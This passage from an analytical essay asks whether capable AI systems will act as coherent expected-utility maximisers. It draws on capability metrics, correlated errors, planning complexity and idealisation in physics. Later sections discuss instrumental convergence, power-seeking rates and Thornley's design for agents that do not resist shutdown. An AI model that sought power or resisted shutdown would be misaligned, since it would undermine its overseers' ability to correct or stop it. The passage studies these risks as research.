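Ngo concluded that even powerful abstractions fit less well when applied to the real world. Yudkowsky thought his arguments about self-improvement were still sound, but that something else had happened before they became relevant. He compared this to a company that worries about serving a million users, then fails because it can't hire enough programmers to build its app.

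Ngo answered that the original forecast had assumed, without saying so, that nothing else would break the abstraction or make it less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed that forecasters should state such assumptions. The argument here needs the same assumption, because even if sufficiently capable agents would be coherent, the systems that first have a large effect on the world might not be.

### Capability is not one number

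The calculation for a gas starts with the number of particles. Several quantities could fill that role for AI, and the same models can rank differently depending on which one is used.

Success varies widely between tasks, even within one company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises estimates from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Between August and October, the company's agents succeeded without human help an estimated 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls such models "jagged" because they reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail others that most people find simple. It proposes describing a model by a profile of its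 strengths and weaknesses.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes a case for using a single number. It places the results of many different benchmarks on one scale, so that people can compare models that took different tests. In a simple model of this kind, a system with capability *C* scores

1 / (1 + e^(*D* − *C*))

on a test of difficulty *D*. It scores 50% when the two are equal, and 73% when its capability is one unit higher.

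A scale like this can rank models well, but it can't be used to establish how quickly anything converges. Suppose an AI's departures from coherence shrink as 1/*C*, so raising *C* from 5 to 10 halves them. Another researcher could measure capability as *K* = e^*C*, which ranks every model in the same order and fits the test scores equally well. On that scale, halving the departures means raising *K* from about 148 to 22,000. Physicists don't have this problem with the number of particles, because they all count particles the same way and agree on what doubling the number means.

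A measure taken directly from training might seem less arbitrary. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to compare models by their perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which they learn from large amounts of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

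Perplexity rises and falls with pretraining loss, and lower values of both are better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that neither reflects reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives two comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than o3 but a lower score, 137 compared with 149.

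If o3 were more coherent than GPT-4.5, coherence would rise with capability on Anthropic's measure and fall with it on Pachocki's. Reinforcement learning is also the training stage most likely to reward results and penalise waste, so a measure that omits it leaves out much of the optimisation pressure that is supposed to make AI coherent.

The computing power used in training is no better as a measure of progress. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He said that many recent gains came from better algorithms, and that computing power tracks progress less well than people expect.

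The argument might work better with a narrower parameter that developers could measure more directly, such as how often training exposes and penalises a particular kind of waste. But the prediction would then depend on how they trained a system, so two equally capable systems could differ.

### What plays the part of the particles?

A gas becomes predictable because the variations of its many particles are nearly independent and mostly cancel. If the parts of an AI system err together, adding more parts helps much less. Suppose *N* parts each push a decision off course by a random amount with spread σ, and every pair has a correlation of ρ. The spread of their average is

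σ × √(1/*N* + ρ(1 − 1/*N*)).

As *N* grows, this approaches σ√ρ instead of zero. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes a large difference.

| Number of parts | Spread if independent | Spread with a correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% of σ | 14% of σ |
| 10,000 | 1% of σ | 10% of σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% of σ | 10% of σ |

Errors in AI systems are likely to be correlated, because copies of a model have the same parameters and all of one model's decisions depend on the same training. When Hägele and colleagues averaged many answers from o4-mini, the random variation cancelled out but the consistent errors remained.

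The counting argument for instrumental convergence is more like thermodynamics, because its simplest version gives each outcome an independent random value. But each set of values represents a different goal an agent might have. The randomness therefore affects how many possible agents would seek power, and doesn't make any one agent's behaviour more regular.

Yudkowsky's argument for coherence relies on removing errors, so it doesn't depend on them cancelling out. Removal can work quickly. If each round of training removes 1% of an agent's remaining tendency to waste money in a certain way, 37% is left after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500.

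But the 1% could be almost any other figure, and it is zero for any kind of waste that training never exposes or doesn't penalise. Physicists can apply the rule for gases so widely because it depends on very little about the particles. For AI, researchers would have to measure the rate for each kind of waste and each training method.

### An approximation or a different system?

In *Approximation and Idealization* (2012), the philosopher of science John Norton distinguishes two ways of using a limit. He defines an approximation as an inexact description of the system we are studying, such as "the energy of this half-litre of air hardly fluctuates". An idealisation, such as a gas with infinitely many particles, is a different system, real or imaginary, whose properties we use to describe the first one inexactly.

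Norton uses a geometrical example to show that the limit of a property can differ from the property of the limiting object. If a ball with a radius of 1 is stretched along one axis into an ever longer ellipsoid, its surface area divided by its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The shape itself approaches an infinitely long cylinder with a radius of 1, whose surface area divided by its volume is 2. Using the cylinder to predict the ratio for a long ellipsoid would therefore give the wrong answer, however long the ellipsoid was.

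Norton argues that physicists generally use the thermodynamic limit as an approximation. They work out what happens to a property of finite systems as those systems grow, and don't need to suppose that an infinite gas exists.

The statement "this AI's choices fit a utility function 95% of the time" is likewise an approximation. A perfectly coherent agent that finds the best plan without effort is an idealisation, because it is a different system from any AI that people could build. It can also mislead us about real AIs. Because it already finds the best plan, it would gain nothing from more computing power to think with. But defenders of instrumental convergence expect advanced AI to seek computing power, among other resources, and they have to derive that prediction from agents whose thinking is limited.

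An agent's behaviour can also change abruptly at a limit. Suppose an agent can collect a prize once, on any day, and the prize grows by $1 a day. With a deadline of 100 days, its best plan is to wait until the last day and collect $100. If the deadline is 1,000 days, it should wait for $1,000. As the deadline gets longer, the best plan gets closer to waiting forever, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

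The ideal agent can still be useful despite these examples, but a forecaster can't just assume that very capable systems will behave almost as it does. The forecaster has to show that the behaviour of limited agents approaches that of the ideal agent.

### Plans that are too hard to find

Computation is one reason why AI may never reach perfect coherence. Planning is hardest when an agent sees only part of the world, as real agents do. Suppose it chooses between two actions at each step and then makes one of two possible observations. A complete plan for *T* steps must give an action for every sequence of observations that could come before each step. That makes 2^*T* − 1 separate choices, so the number of possible plans is

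2^(2^*T* − 1).

For five steps there are about 2 billion plans. For ten there are about 10³⁰⁸.

A clever algorithm doesn't need to check every plan. But Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan in problems of this kind, over a limited number of steps, is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the problem's size. Those problems include everything in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A fast, exact planning method would therefore prove that P equals NP, meaning that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Whether P equals NP is still an open question, though most computer scientists expect that it doesn't.

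The problem is even harder if there is no limit on the number of steps. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that, in this case, no algorithm can always determine whether there is a plan with more than a given chance of reaching its goal. Their result holds whether or not P equals NP.

These theorems apply to methods that must work on every problem. Many practical problems have a structure that makes them easier, and a system can often find a good plan without finding the best one. The theorems therefore rule out perfect planning in general, but we can infer little from them about how far a capable AI would fall short on an ordinary task. They also limit anyone hoping to exploit the AI's mistakes, because a flaw in a complicated plan may be as hard for an outsider to compute as it was for the AI.

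### Harder tasks for better systems

People give more capable systems harder work, which can keep those systems just as far from the limit. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake on 1% of steps. It completes 37% of 100-step tasks without a serious mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰). If its error rate falls to 0.1%, that figure rises to 90%. But if users then give it 1,000-step tasks, the figure falls back to 37%.

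OpenAI's data show why this complicates measurement. According to EconoTimes, the share of tasks its agents completed without help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the increase doesn't measure capability alone. If researchers chose harder tasks within each time range, the agents could have improved more than the figures suggest.

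A defender can fairly reply that the agent has still become more reliable on its old tasks. A system that has stopped taking circular taxi rides doesn't start again when someone asks it to design a factory. So the prediction can become more reliable for a fixed set of tasks, as Yudkowsky's argument implies.

However, his argument covers only the waste people can foresee. Someone who understands taxi fares can see that a circular trip is wasteful, but may not know whether a plan for a factory wastes half its steel. As AI takes on work that people understand less well, the prediction could stay true but cover a smaller share of what AI does.

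### Designing an agent that stops short

Developers might also choose to keep a system away from the limit. Thornley's work on incomplete preferences led him to propose a way of building agents that don't resist shutdown. Such an agent would prefer one future to another only if shutdown comes at the same time in both.

Suppose the agent earns coins, and will have 5 if it is shut down on Monday or 10 if it is shut down on Friday. It prefers a Monday shutdown with 5 coins to one with 4, and a Friday shutdown with 10 coins to one with 9. But it has no preference between a Monday shutdown and a Friday shutdown, however many coins it would have in each case.

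Now suppose that Monday and Friday are equally likely, and the agent can pay one coin to ensure that shutdown comes on Friday. An agent that maximised its expected number of coins would pay, because 9 coins for certain is better than an average of 7.5. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each day. Paying would leave it with 4 coins instead of 5 if shutdown came on Monday, and 9 instead of 10 if it came on Friday. Paying is worse in both cases, so the agent doesn't pay.

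The agent can still be very capable. It could keep getting better at earning coins by Monday and by Friday, and it could maximise expected utility within each group of futures. Because it never compares options across groups, Petersen's guarantee applies, and making choices wouldn't gradually close the gap.

Thornley and colleagues tested a training method for this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). They placed small agents in simple grid worlds where the agents could collect coins and delay shutdown. The training reduced the reward of an agent that kept choosing the same shutdown time. The agents learned to vary their choice while still collecting coins effectively.

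A grid world is much simpler than the settings in which people use advanced AI, and other parts of training could work against the design. For example, if a developer rewards a system for the total value of its work, regardless of when it is shut down, the system has a reason to compare futures of different lengths. The proposal therefore depends on developers keeping such rewards out of training, even when a competitor uses them. Still, it shows that a system could choose coherently on most matters and be indifferent to shutdown, if developers deliberately trained it that way.

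### Using a limit before reaching it

The best reply to all these obstacles is that a prediction can be useful long before a system reaches the limit, as it is for gases. A nearly coherent AI could be almost as predictable as a perfectly coherent one.

Physicists can rely on this reply because they know how far a real gas departs from the limit. Yudkowsky told Ngo that real-world messiness is no objection to an abstraction unless the critic can say which way it shifts the result. Ngo answered that it predictably shifts the result away from the abstraction. To forecast how AI will behave, we also need to know the size of that shift.

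Zhou and Ackerman found that fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fit. That is close to the limit for predicting one similar choice, but if the errors were independent, a forecaster would get 20 choices in a row right only 32% of the time (0.944²⁰). That isn't good enough to forecast an outcome that one mispredicted choice in the 20 could change completely. The figure also comes from stated preferences, so it may not apply to what the models would do in an unfamiliar situation.

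Power-seeking depends even more on how close a system is to the limit. In the earlier example of agents with five safe outcomes, 91% would try to gain power with a 99% chance of success, but only 3% would try with a 50% chance. A forecaster who knew only that the chance of success eventually approaches 100% as agents grow more capable couldn't tell which figure was closer to the truth for the next system.

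Extending a trend still requires an estimate. Suppose a system with a capability score of 120 departs from its best-fitting utility function in 20% of its choices, and one with a score of 140 does so in 10%. Both curves below fit these invented measurements exactly, but departures halve with every 20 points on one and level off at 8% on the other.

| Capability score | Departures keep halving | Departures level off |
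|---|---|---|
| 120 | 20% | 20% |
| 140 | 10% | 10% |
| 160 | 5% | 8.3% |
| 180 | 2.5% | 8.1% |
| Limit | 0% | 8% |

At a score of 160, the two curves differ by about three percentage points, which researchers might miss in a small experiment. At 180, one curve has more than three times as many departures as the other. To choose between them, researchers would have to test more capable systems on the same tasks or find out why the remaining departures persist. Hard computation, gaps that don't disadvantage the agent, and deliberate design could each produce the curve that levels off.
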